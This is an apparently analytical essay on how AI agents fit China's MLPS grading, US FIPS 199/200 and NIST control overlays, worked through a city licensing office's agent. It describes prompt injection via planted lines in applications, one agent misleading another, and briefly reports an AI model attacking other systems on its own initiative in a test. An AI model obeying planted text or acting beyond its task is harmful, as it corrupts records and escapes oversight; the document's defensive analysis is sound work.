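An operator that grades its system at level 1 can confirm the level itself. From level 2 upwards, it must have experts review the grade, get its sector's authority to approve it, and file it with the police. The operator must regrade the system if the police reject the level, or if changes to the information or the service alter the harm that a compromise could do. From level 3 upwards, an accredited body must test the system every year.

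MLPS filings also help the police keep track of organisations that handle data in their area, according to a Ministry of Public Security official in Guangming Online's *网络数据安全新规今起施行 公安部有关负责人答问* (2026). If an office connects an agent to its register and never updates the filing, the police's record will be out of date.

The 2020 matrix still appears to be current. In October 2025 the standard's entry in a commercial catalogue of Chinese standards, *GB/T 22240-2020*, listed it as valid and showed no later version. TC260's draft guide to AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), still referred readers to GB/T 22240 in January 2026. There has been some change around the standard. The Ministry of Public Security sent out a letter on MLPS work in March 2025 and a further explanation in April, according to the industry report *网络安全 2026* (2026).

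### How the United States calculates a level

The American standard, NIST's FIPS 199 (2004), gives confidentiality, integrity and availability separate impact values of low, moderate or high. Harm to people counts as high if it involves loss of life or serious life-threatening injury. Federal agencies must use the standard for most of their systems, and a city office may adopt it voluntarily.

An agency starts by rating each type of information on a system. It writes the result, called the security category (SC), in this form:

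```
SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}
```

NIST gives the example of a purchasing system that holds sensitive contract information and routine administrative information:

```
SC contract information       = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}
SC administrative information = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}
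```

A system's value for each objective is the highest value of any information on it, which NIST calls the high water mark. The purchasing system is therefore (moderate, moderate, low). Confidentiality can be "not applicable" for a type of information that is public, but never for a whole system, because every system has inner workings to protect.

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, then reduces the three values to a single level, which is again the highest. If *t* stands for a type of information on the system and *o* for one of the three objectives,

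level = max over all *t* and *o* of impact(*t*, *o*).

The purchasing system is therefore moderate-impact. NIST takes the highest value because the three objectives depend on one another, so the loss of one usually affects the others. For example, a thief who reads an officer's password has at first only broken confidentiality, but can then log in and alter the register.

*Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri) provides a set of security controls, called a baseline, for each of the three levels, plus a privacy baseline that applies at any level.

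Taking the highest value can be expensive when a system's needs are uneven. NIST describes a power plant's control system whose sensor data isn't secret but must be correct and available. The system is high-impact, so the plant starts from the high baseline for confidentiality too. Agencies that find three levels too coarse can subdivide them, according to *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a copy of one of NIST's controls. China's control standard, GB/T 22239, is a little more flexible, because a level-3 system whose service was rated level 2 can meet the level-2 requirements for service.

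The power plant example also shows that the calculation only sets a minimum. The highest confidentiality value of any information on the system is low, but the plant's managers raise the system's value to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system itself works. An office could likewise raise a system's value to account for an agent.

### The mailbox and the register

Suppose the licensing office adopts the American method and grades its enquiry mailbox and its register as separate systems:

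```
SC enquiry mailbox  = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}
SC licence register = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}
```

The office graded the mailbox when people used it mostly to ask about opening hours, and a leaked or lost enquiry would have been a small nuisance. The register gets a high value for integrity because a false licence could lead to a fatal fire at a market stall. It also holds traders' home addresses, and inspectors can manage without it for a morning but not for a week. Under FIPS 200, the mailbox is low-impact and the register is high-impact. (Now that applications arrive by email with home addresses in them, the mailbox's confidentiality should probably be moderate, but this makes no difference to what follows.)

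When officers did the work, no software connected the mailbox to the register. The agent reads the mailbox and writes to the register in the same task, so a low-rated source now supplies the input to a high-rated function.

This changes how much harm a compromise of the mailbox could do. Suppose an intruder breaks into the mailbox, which has only the low baseline, and edits a stored application. An officer might have been fooled too, but she would have had a chance to notice. The agent may put the false details straight into the register. If harm can travel this way, the mailbox's integrity value should be the highest among all the systems that its contents can change:

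effective integrity(*x*) = max {integrity(*y*) : text in *x* can change *y*},

where *x* itself counts as one of the *y*. For the mailbox this is max {low, high} = high. Neither of the NIST standards contains this formula, but it follows from rating a system by the harm that its compromise could cause. NIST also expects agencies to revisit their categories throughout a system's life.

The same reasoning applies to everything else the agent reads. If it reads text from nine low-rated systems and writes to one high-rated register, all ten need a high integrity value. Grading saves money only when some systems can stay at a low level, so one agent connected to many systems could remove most of the savings.

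Even then, the office would be exposed to prompt injection. The high baseline would make it harder for an intruder to edit stored mail, but an applicant could plant an instruction in a stall plan and send it in a genuine email, without editing anything. A protection level expresses how much harm a compromise would do, but the office also needs to know how far it can trust a system's contents.

The risk of connecting two systems can be harder to see when their levels are similar. The broadcasting regulator suggests level 2 for both the email systems and the e-government systems of organisations at city level and below. If a licensing office copied these suggestions, its agent would connect two level-2 systems, and comparing their levels would not reveal the risk.

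### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Computer scientists were writing rules for flows between levels decades before anyone built such agents. In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the research organisation MITRE, developed a model for the US Air Force. It was meant to protect secrets on a computer that people with different clearances shared. Every program and every file has a secrecy level, and a program has to obey two restrictions:

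- It may read only files at or below its own level ("no read up").
- It may write only to files at or above its own level ("no write down").

The restriction on writing prevents a corrupted program with a high clearance from copying a secret into a file that anyone can open.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these restrictions a few years later to protect integrity. In his model, a file's level shows how reliable it is. A program may read only files at or above its own level and write only to files at or below it, so unreliable data can't spread into reliable data.

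Suppose a program *p* reads from *x* and writes to *y*. Bell-LaPadula requires

secrecy(*x*) ≤ secrecy(*p*) ≤ secrecy(*y*),

so information can only move to places that are at least as secret. Biba requires

integrity(*x*) ≥ integrity(*p*) ≥ integrity(*y*),

so information can only move to places that need no more reliability than its source has.

The office's impact values can stand in for these levels. This is only an approximation for integrity, because NIST's value measures harm instead of reliability. But strangers write most of what is in the mailbox, so low is the right level for it in Biba's sense too. To move a request from the mailbox to the register, the agent would have to satisfy

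low ≥ integrity(agent) ≥ high,

which no level can do:

| Integrity level of the agent | Reading the mailbox (low) | Writing to the register (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Moderate | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| High | Forbidden | Allowed |

The agent therefore breaks Biba's rule whatever level the office gives it. The office can't solve this by grading more carefully, because the agent's job is to turn strangers' emails into register entries.

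The same task doesn't break the Bell-LaPadula rule. The mailbox's secrecy is low and the register's is moderate, so an agent at either level may read the mailbox and write to the register. But if the agent uses a case file with moderate secrecy to reply to an applicant, it writes to a lower level, which the rule forbids. Strictly applied, the rule would even stop the agent from telling a café owner what is in his own file. This is one reason FIDES uses lists of permitted readers instead of a single scale.

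Officers also break Biba's rule, since they read the same emails and change the same register. Offices accept this because an officer is supposed to check an application before acting on it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson built a model of commercial security around such checks, in which outside data may enter a trusted record only through an approved procedure that either turns it into valid data or rejects it. The licensing agent is a poor choice for this procedure, because the email it is checking can influence its judgement. A fixed rule in the register that refuses renewals longer than a year is a much better choice.

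Biba also described a milder policy, under which a program may read less reliable data but its level then drops to that of the data. The licensing agent would start at the high level and lose the right to write to the register as soon as it read its first email. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

### Three ways to grade an agent

Both grading methods are older than agents of this kind, so the office has to decide how the licensing agent fits into them. It could give the agent the highest level assigned to anything the agent accesses, divide the work among agents at different levels, or treat the agent as a user and not grade it.

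#### The highest level it reaches

Under this approach, the agent is a separate system and takes the highest value of anything it can reach. The licensing agent would be rated (moderate, high, moderate), like the register, and would need the high baseline.

The closest precedent in the Chinese guide is for cloud platforms. The broadcasting regulator wants a platform's level to be, in principle, no lower than that of any system running on it. Someone who controls the platform can affect all those systems, just as someone who controls an agent can affect every system it can access. The comparison is imperfect because a platform usually has complete control over what runs on it, while the office can limit an agent to adding one entry.

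The burden of the high baseline depends on how many things the agent does. The baseline would cover the agent's software, keys and notes, and presumably the model provider's service if the office doesn't run the model itself. It would apply even when the agent answers questions about opening hours. Adding a single tool could raise the agent's level. If a Chinese office connected a level-2 agent to a level-3 payment system, the agent would become level 3, and the office would need another expert review, a new filing and annual tests.

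This gives the office a good reason to limit the agent's reach, because that is the main way to lower its level. Having an officer approve every entry wouldn't lower it, because NIST requires agencies to determine a system's level before they choose its controls.

Whatever its level, the agent would still read strangers' emails, and the high baseline doesn't affect how the model responds to a planted line.

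#### Separate agents for separate levels

The office could instead run a low-level agent that reads emails and a high-level agent that writes to the register. Each agent would follow Biba's rule within its own system, but the low-level agent would still have to pass information up to the high-level one. If it passes free text, that text can include an injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues got one CaMeL-protected agent to mislead another this way.

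The link therefore has to carry something that ordinary software can check. Suppose the reading agent may send only the number of tables, from zero to six, and whether the application is a renewal, which allows 7 × 2 = 14 possible messages. The office can decide beforehand what each should lead to, and no email can produce any other message. An attacker could still make the agent send "six" when the pavement has room for two, so the register would also have to check the number against the limit for that address.

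With this design, the reading agent can stay at a low level, or at moderate if the applications contain personal details. But the office has to maintain two agents with separate accounts and logs, and officers have to handle every letter that doesn't fit the form. Agents running CaMeL also completed fewer professional tasks, but the drop might be smaller for the licensing office because its applications are more uniform.

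Splitting the register may be easier than splitting the agent. The register has a high integrity value because it holds permits for stalls with gas stoves, but a false permit for café tables would do much less damage. If the office moved the café permits to a separate register, it might rate that register (low, moderate, low). An agent that could write only to that register and read only the applicant's case file would have access to nothing rated high. Inspectors would have to consult two registers, but that would probably be less of a burden than running the whole agent at the high level.

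Both countries' texts allow such divisions. The Chinese guide lets operators split a large system into several so that each gets the protection it needs. Each part must have a clearly responsible organisation and a relatively independent business function, and an agent that only fills in a form for another agent might not meet the second condition. FIPS 200 requires agencies to authorise connections between systems and to control communications at important internal boundaries, which would cover the link between the two agents.

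#### A user of the register

Neither regime assigns protection levels to users, so by far the cheapest approach on paper is for the office to treat the agent as a user. The mailbox can then stay low-impact and the register high-impact, and the agent only needs an account with suitable rights.

FIPS 200 offers some support for it. NIST requires agencies to limit access to authorised users, "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", and devices. Agencies must also identify such processes and limit them to the kinds of transaction that the users may carry out. An agent that looks up a licence for an officer fits this description well. When it handles the café owner's application overnight, it is less clear which authorised user it is acting for, because the owner isn't one and the officer may not know that the application exists.

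Other requirements in the same standard only make sense for people. Agencies have to train their staff in security, make sure that people in responsible positions are trustworthy, and formally sanction those who break the rules. The office can test an agent but can't discipline it, and the model may behave differently after the developer's next update. An agent that misunderstands an instruction could also make hundreds of wrong entries in the time an officer might make a few.

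Registering the agent only as a user also leaves part of it without a protection level. Its software, keys and notes have to be on some machine, and the office still has to assign that machine a level.

### Whether the rules settle the choice

FIPS 199 comes closest to settling this, in a footnote about running programs. NIST acknowledges that these programs also need protection and could have their own categories, but leaves them out "in the interest of simplification". It assumes that the ratings of all the information on a system already reflect the worst that could happen. That assumption is reasonable for a program that works on information in its own system. But the licensing agent's machine may hold only a prompt, some notes and a key, while the worst harm the agent could do is in the register.

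Under another footnote, password files and cryptographic keys need protection that matches the most sensitive user information the system processes, stores or transmits. The licensing agent transmits register entries, so its key would need protection at the register's level even if the rest of its machine needed less.

As a result, two offices could run the same agent and rate it differently. One might count only the information that stays on the agent's machine and rate the machine low-impact, while the other might count everything the agent can change and rate it high-impact. Both could defend their rating from the standard's text, but the second office has the better argument, because the standard is meant to match protection to potential harm. An auditor who compared the two ratings would wrongly conclude that one agent was far less dangerous than the other.

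The Chinese guide has a similar gap. It doesn't mention agents, and the cloud rule applies to them only by analogy. It does require an operator to regrade a system if a change in its information or service alters the potential harm, and connecting an agent may well alter it. TC260 tells operators of AI applications to follow MLPS for system security and testing, but adds no rule for an agent's level.

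Work in progress may not settle the question either. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) proposes control overlays for single agents and groups of agents, but an overlay adjusts a baseline, and an agency would still need a level to choose the baseline. China's draft method for grading AI applications is open for comment until September 2027, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The method covers the security of the application, not the MLPS level of the system that runs it.

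For now, the licensing office could reasonably combine two of the approaches. It could grade the machine that runs the agent at the highest level the agent reaches, and give the agent a narrowly limited user account in the register. The mailbox could then keep its low rating, as long as the register checks every entry against fixed rules or an officer approves it. Without such a check, a change to an email could still change a licence, and the mailbox would need the same integrity value as the register.

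## How China fits agents into its Multi-Level Protection Scheme

A licensing office in a Chinese city would have to grade its register under MLPS whether or not it used an agent. Chinese regulators have not rewritten the grading rules for agents. Between October 2025 and September 2026, they published at least eight separate guides, policies and drafts on AI, and left MLPS to cover the underlying information systems. One reason is probably that the Ministry of Public Security runs MLPS, while most of the AI documents come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) or from TC260, the standards committee, which wrote its AI frameworks under the CAC's guidance.

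### Large models in government

The CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, issued the earliest of these documents, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines list 13 uses for models in government, from answering the public's questions to predicting disasters. The closest to the licensing agent's job is "assistance with paperwork", in which a model fills in forms, helps staff review documents and tracks progress.

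The two agencies tell departments to define the limits of each use and to keep models in a "supportive" role. Futian's "digital employees" fit this, since staff still decide on the permit. The licensing agent would also fit while it drafted decisions for an officer, but arguably not once it granted permits by itself. Yet the guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents, in a single sentence that sets no limit on what the agents may do. An official could cite that sentence to justify automating café permits, but a colleague who cited the supportive role in objection would have the better argument, because the guidelines instruct departments to keep models in that role and only encourage them to experiment with agents.

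Departments must verify users' identities, control access, and intercept attacks such as prompt injection and resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads a model with work. They must also keep logs, audit them regularly, and test a model's configuration and connected data before launch. These duties suit a model that answers questions, but the guidelines don't cover which privileges an agent should have or how to reverse its actions. Adaptive attacks on filters have also shown that interception is a weak defence by itself.

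The rules on secrets are stricter. Departments must keep classified information off the internet and install "guardrails" that stop staff from entering state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. They must also guard against leaks from combining many pieces of sensitive data. Such leaks are a greater concern with agents than with chatbots, because an agent that can search 12,000 case files could list every trader's home address in minutes. Departments follow the national secrecy authority's requirements for classified systems.

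The English translation of the guidelines never mentions MLPS. The CAC asks for a "categorized and graded" system for governing large models, but doesn't connect this system to the MLPS levels that the police already keep on file. The duty to follow MLPS still applies, because it comes from the Cybersecurity Law.

The guidelines could still affect MLPS grading because they encourage governments to share systems. Under the guidelines, county-level governments should in principle use the models and computing power of the government above them, and prefecture-level cities deploy models under their province's unified requirements. A licensing office might therefore run its own register but use the province's model. If the rule for cloud platforms applied by analogy, a provincial platform serving even one level-3 register would need to be at least level 3. A weakness in the platform would affect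 every office using it, but the province could fix it for all of them at once.

### Five risk grades from TC260

In January 2026 TC260 proposed a separate grading system for AI applications. TC260's draft guide is a "practice guide", a type of document that the committee's secretariat publishes to explain standards and offer advice. It sets out these planning steps:

1. The organisation identifies the application's risks, using Framework 2.0 as a reference.
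2. It assigns one of five grades (low, general, relatively large, major or particularly major risk), based on those risks, the setting and how intelligent the system is.
3. It assesses the AI security maturity of every organisation that builds or runs the application.
4. It improves or replaces any organisation whose maturity level is lower than the application's grade.
5. It plans safety measures, including ways for a person to take over with one click, return to an earlier version or shut the system down.

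If the application's grade is *g* and the organisations have maturity levels *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the fourth step requires

min(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) ≥ *g*,

so the least mature organisation determines whether the project can go ahead. A city office that bought its agent from a highly rated supplier could still fail, because the office runs the agent and has to meet the same level. It can't very well replace itself. It could let the province run the agent, which is roughly what the CAC wants anyway.

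The draft has a few provisions that suit agents well. TC260 wants access controls on local servers to cover services and processes as well as people, so they would apply to an agent even without a human user. Organisations should check third-party tools for known, exploitable flaws, and keep records of who chose the model and how they deployed it. They should repeat their safety tests every year and whenever the setting, the system's intelligence or the scale of use changes significantly. If such a change means the safety design no longer works, they should return to the planning stage.

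The guide's instruction to follow MLPS appears only in Annex F, which TC260 marks as informative, alongside similar entries on personal information, data security, encryption and critical infrastructure. An informative annex normally adds no requirements of its own. That makes little practical difference here because the law already requires compliance with MLPS, but it does mean that the draft does not explain how the two grades relate.

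### The official response to OpenClaw

OpenClaw's spread in early 2026 forced regulators to address agents specifically. In March, China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, warned that the software combined weak default settings with extensive system permissions. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), a summary from Thailand's equivalent centre, mentions finance and energy among the sectors at risk.

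State institutions set their own limits. UCAS told OpenClaw users at the university to run it under a dedicated account with few privileges, never as an administrator, and to keep university passwords, bank details and classified research data out of it. Its checklist also includes an authentication token of at least 32 random characters. Offices still used such agents. Futian launched its system in March, and in April AIIA described trials in finance, manufacturing and government that relied on private installations, isolated internal networks and minimal privileges.

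On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued joint guidance. Cui reports that it has separate recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud service providers and developers. Ordinary users should install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*. Dividing the advice this way makes sense because each group controls something different. Users can choose which computer to put at risk, only developers can change the defaults for everyone, and cloud providers can close exposed gateways on thousands of machines before the owners have heard of the problem.

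#### From one product to agents in general

TC260 followed on 31 March with a draft practice guide, which MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes as covering open-source "OpenClaw class" agents. The committee took comments for two weeks and published the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *China*. By then the guide's title referred to "intelligent agents" in general.

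The final guidelines set security requirements for assessing, preparing, deploying, using and suspending an agent. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that an agent must pass a security assessment before use. The requirement is weaker than "must" suggests because the document is another practice guide, but an organisation that skipped the assessment and then lost data would struggle to justify skipping it.

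*TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from the technology trade group USITO, describes the guidelines as helping individuals and organisations follow the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data security and personal information. The Cybersecurity Law includes the MLPS duty.

On 8 May, between the draft and the final version, three central bodies (the CAC, the planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology) issued Implementation Opinions on the use and development of agents. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Zhao, 2026), an article by a law professor at Beihang University, quotes their definition of an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. TC260's January draft described memory only as something agents generally have.

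An office would have a weak case for arguing that an agent with a fresh memory for each application falls outside the new definition, because TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), the successor to Framework 2.0, counts the context of the current task as short-term memory.

Framework 3.0 puts the risks of agents in their own group. They were hard to find in Framework 2.0's broad classes. The group covers misuse of identity and privileges, faulty reasoning and planning, attacks through tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. An applicant who gets the agent to save other people's addresses in its notes would exploit the memory risk. TC260 also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may attack other systems on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. An appendix gives a framework for managing agent risks.

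### The two drafts of July

On 15 July TC260 released a draft national standard for grading AI applications, which would turn the January guide's five grades into a common method. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) gives the draft's Chinese title as 网络安全技术 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法. Developers and operators would first classify an application by its sector and setting, its task (such as producing content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and its capability and autonomy.

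They would then grade it by combining the probability of a risk with the severity of its impact. China Briefing reports that an appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, "cognition and derivative risks", and ethics. The highest result determines the overall grade.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert give 13 September 2027 as the end of the comment period. China Briefing reads the fourteen-month period as a sign that the committee expects many comments, but the year may be a mistake. 13 September 2026 was exactly sixty days after the draft's release, and if that was the real deadline, the consultation has already closed.

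On 29 July TC260 published a draft practice guide on how agents interact. It accepted comments until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*. The subject matters to an office whose licensing agent relies on its inspection agent. In June, China's market regulator had approved a series of national standards on connecting agents. 21世纪经济报道's *工信部：推进AI隐私保护等标准研制* (2026) lists identity impersonation and data leaks among the problems the standards address.

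The documents differ in what an authority could do to an office that ignored them:

| Document | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| MLPS duty in the Cybersecurity Law | Law in force | Binding, with penalties |
| Large models in government, October 2025 | Policy guidelines | A reference for departments, though superiors may insist on it |
| AI applications, January 2026 | Draft practice guide | Advisory |
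| OpenClaw, 22 March 2026 | Security guidance | Advisory |
| Implementation Opinions, 8 May 2026 | Policy of three central bodies | Directs officials' work, normally without penalties of its own |
| Deploying and using agents, 1 July 2026 | Final practice guide | Advisory |
| Grading AI applications, 15 July 2026 | Draft national standard | None yet, and probably voluntary when final |
| Interaction between agents, 29 July 2026 | Draft practice guide | Advisory when final |
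| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Governance framework | Advisory |

Companies in China may have to follow standards that are officially voluntary. According to China Briefing, regulators often use recommended standards as a benchmark when checking whether companies comply with binding laws, and state-owned enterprises may require conformity in their tenders. A supplier that wanted to sell agents to a city might have to follow the grading standard years before any law required it.

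### Two grades for one agent

If TC260 finalises its method, the licensing office would have to deal with two five-step scales. An MLPS level reflects only the harm a compromise would do, while the AI grade also depends on probability. If *M* stands for the MLPS matrix and *G* for the draft's way of combining probability with severity, then

MLPS level = max over information and service of *M*(interest harmed, damage),

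AI grade = max over the five risk domains of *G*(probability, severity).

TC260's method grades a use of AI rather than an information system, and it counts harm that occurs without any compromise. If the agent misreads a smudged plan and approves a dangerous stall, the mistake counts towards the AI grade even though nobody attacked anything.

The two results can therefore disagree. Suppose the office has put its register at MLPS level 3 and given the agent's machine the same level. The following changes would affect the scales differently:

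| Change | MLPS level | AI grade |
|---|---|---|
| Officers stop approving each permit | Stays at 3, because a false entry does the same harm | Probably rises, because the agent now decides instead of supporting a decision |
| The office switches to a model that obeys far fewer injections | Stays at 3 | May fall, because an incident is less likely |
| The agent moves to a separate register that holds only café permits | May fall, because a false entry does less harm | May fall for the same reason |
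| The office adds a public chatbot that gives advice on gas stoves, on a separate machine | The new machine might be level 2 | The chatbot could get a high grade, because bad advice could injure someone |

The first change matters most for security because it removes the main check on a hijacked agent. An auditor who looked only at MLPS levels would miss it. The AI grade would probably reflect it, which is the best reason for having a second scale. In the second row, however, the AI grade could fall too far. An office might lower its estimate of the probability because a new model did well against a fixed list of attacks, but that result is a poor guide to how the model would do against attackers who adapt.

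TC260's July draft classifies applications by setting, task and intelligence, while its Framework 3.0 grades risks by setting, intelligence and scale. A good method would need both task and scale, to distinguish an agent that grants permits from one that drafts them, and one office's agent from a provincial agent serving a hundred offices. The July draft could, however, account for scale through the severity of the impact.

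#### Which grade governs

For now MLPS governs, because the law requires it and doesn't require AI grading. A low AI grade would not excuse the office from any of its level-3 duties, and even a finished grading standard couldn't change that if it were voluntary.

A high AI grade can still add work, because the January draft would have the office raise its own maturity or find a more mature supplier, and plan how a person could take over from the agent. None of this conflicts with MLPS, so the office can apply both sets of measures and follow the stricter one where they overlap. It could also schedule its yearly AI safety tests alongside the MLPS test, but they would have to remain separate because a well-protected server can still run a model that follows instructions from strangers.

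Using two five-level scales creates confusion as well as paperwork. Level three means something different on each, and officials will be tempted to treat the two as equivalent. In June, CAICT and the news site Xinhuanet published another five-level scale, for the security of assistant agents. It runs from L1, for basic protection, to L5, for products that can resist advanced and persistent attackers. A higher level on this scale means a more secure product, whereas a higher AI grade means greater risk from how someone uses it.

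The guide calls for defences at each point where an agent can fail, including isolated sessions for memory, minimal permissions for tools, and human review of dangerous operations. For government use, it also requires data to stay within the department's domain, the agent to use the government's unified identity system, and people to review the agent's work. It also requires an ideological check on content, which has little to do with system compromise. The L scale can help a buyer, but a supplier could still sell an L5 agent that fails the government requirements because it sends case files to an outside server.

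### Whether MLPS needs its own AI rules

Chinese experts broadly agree that existing arrangements don't suit AI well, but they disagree about what to change. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI security. Whether MLPS fits AI also came up that month at a conference on the scheme in Chengdu, which the Global Times covered in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026). The scheme is still expanding at the top, and at the same event an organisation received China's first filing certificate for a level-5 system.

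Wu Jiangxing, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued there that generative AI has no definite security boundary. He said that exercises in which one team attacks a system and another defends it can't deal with most AI problems, because these occur without an attacker. This is a difficulty for MLPS, because an accredited tester could find every weak password in the licensing office and still not discover that the agent will delete licences when a manager asks it to "clear out" the expired ones. Wu wants trusted safety tests for AI, modelled on those for cars. These could work as a separate system of product testing, without any change to MLPS.

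Feng Dengguo, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for the scheme to match the digital age and become more practical, systematic and intelligent. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, urged the government to pass the Regulation on MLPS, which would give the scheme more detailed legal rules. In Ma's account, neither proposal includes specific requirements for agents.

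At the conference, the Ministry of Public Security's MLPS centre and a national engineering research centre released a white paper on graded protection and testing for generative AI. They wrote it with 30 other organisations under the guidance of the ministry's cyber security bureau. It examines the risks, explores how to apply MLPS to them and makes recommendations. The white paper doesn't bind operators, but the ministry could turn its ideas into MLPS requirements.

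GB/T 22239, the scheme's control standard, sets a precedent for this with its extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile devices, the internet of things and industrial control systems. A section on agents could require, for instance, that every agent at level 3 has its own identity and can't write to its own logs. Testers would then have to check both requirements each year. The argument against adding such a section is that MLPS standards change too slowly. TC260 has revised its AI framework every year since 2024, while the MLPS grading standard dates from 2020. A rule written for the agents of 2026 might still be in force long after people had stopped building agents that way.

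In his article published on 4 December, Zhao notes that the Cybersecurity Law imposes its duties mainly on network operators, but an agent's developer, provider, deployer and user can each contribute to the same incident. He proposes extending security duties to all four, according to how much control each had over the risk. In the licensing office, the developer would be responsible for how the model responds to planted text, and the office for giving the agent access to every case file.

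This fits the way such attacks work better than a rule that holds the operator responsible for everything, since the operator can't retrain the model. But it could lead to long disputes because, as Zhao observes, the causes are intertwined and hard to establish. To address this, he proposes keeping logs and auditing agents' behaviour. He also wants developers to tell users in plain terms what granting a permission could lead to, because some users clearly don't know.

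Xinhuanet's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) reports that Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, called in July for graded management of high-risk agents. This would include assessment, certification and clear responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and operate them. He also argued that trust based on identity may fail when an agent operates a system as a person would.

#### A mandatory standard for agents

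China has begun work on binding rules for agents, but outside MLPS. In July the national standards authority approved a plan for a mandatory standard called Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications. Xinhuanet's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) describes it as the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with CNCERT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and the CAC's parent office oversees the work. The drafters want requirements that testers can check and that can serve as a legal basis for supervision and market access.

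The standard will cover agents that serve the public, but it isn't clear whether the licensing agent would count. The café owner never logs in to it or gives it a task. He emails the office, and the agent reads the email and replies. The office could call the agent an internal tool, although the person most affected by its decisions is a member of the public. If the final standard allowed that classification, it would exclude many of the agents that read the most untrusted content.

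China is also preparing more specialised standards. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has consulted on plans for standards covering agent interfaces and the security of the Model Context Protocol. In July, TC260's AI working group discussed standards for particular industries, and 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that drafts for six fields would soon be open for comment.

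China's new five-year plan for information technology also calls for a better system for assessing and filing agents, according to Zhao's article. Depending on the system's design, a city office might have to file its register with the police and its agent with the internet regulator. The police might then have a record of a level-3 register that only officers can change, while the internet regulator has a record of an agent that changes the same register all day. Neither authority would notice the contradiction unless they compared their files.

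## How the United States and South Korea fit agents into their graded regimes

China has kept its MLPS levels and is developing a second scale for AI. The United States has also kept its levels, but NIST wants to cover agents by adjusting the controls that each level requires. South Korea is replacing a single rule for government networks with grades for the data on them.

### Tailoring a baseline

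If the licensing office follows the American standards and has rated both its register and the agent's machine high-impact, it starts from the high baseline, a list of controls from NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). The catalogue is meant to protect against human error and structural failure as well as hostile attack, so it can also apply to an agent that deletes licences by mistake.

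Ross and Pillitteri describe a baseline as a starting point. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from the catalogue, but they tailor the baseline to their own work and risks. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, list several ways to do this, which the office might use as follows:

- **Scoping:** The agent runs on a server without a wireless connection, so the office drops the controls on wireless access.
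- **Compensating controls:** The agent can't confirm a login on a phone, as an officer does. The office relies instead on fifteen-minute tokens tied to a secret key.
- **Parameters:** Many controls contain blanks, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. The office fills them in.
- **Further specification:** The office adds that the register itself must enforce the one-year limit on renewals, whatever the agent requests.

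If offices each tailored controls separately, they would produce different sets for much the same agent. A control overlay is published tailoring that others can reuse. It can add, change or remove controls, and any interested group may write one. According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, an overlay can start from a baseline or stand on its own.

NIST states that organisations don't have to use the overlays it is preparing for AI, although federal agencies must still meet the minimum requirements that apply to them. An overlay doesn't change the system's protection level.

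### NIST's overlay project

NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays on 14 August 2025. In October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers.

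In NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the multi-agent case covers agents that coordinate their actions. The concept paper's example of an agent is an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. That is an easier case than the licensing agent, which reads strangers' applications and grants permits.

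In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the first two documents and a plan for the whole series:

| Planned report | Subject | Published by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Nothing |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | Nothing |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Nothing |

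The third column is based on the project page, which NIST last updated on 20 October. Fourteen months after the concept paper, the page listed no draft overlay for agents or any other kind of AI.

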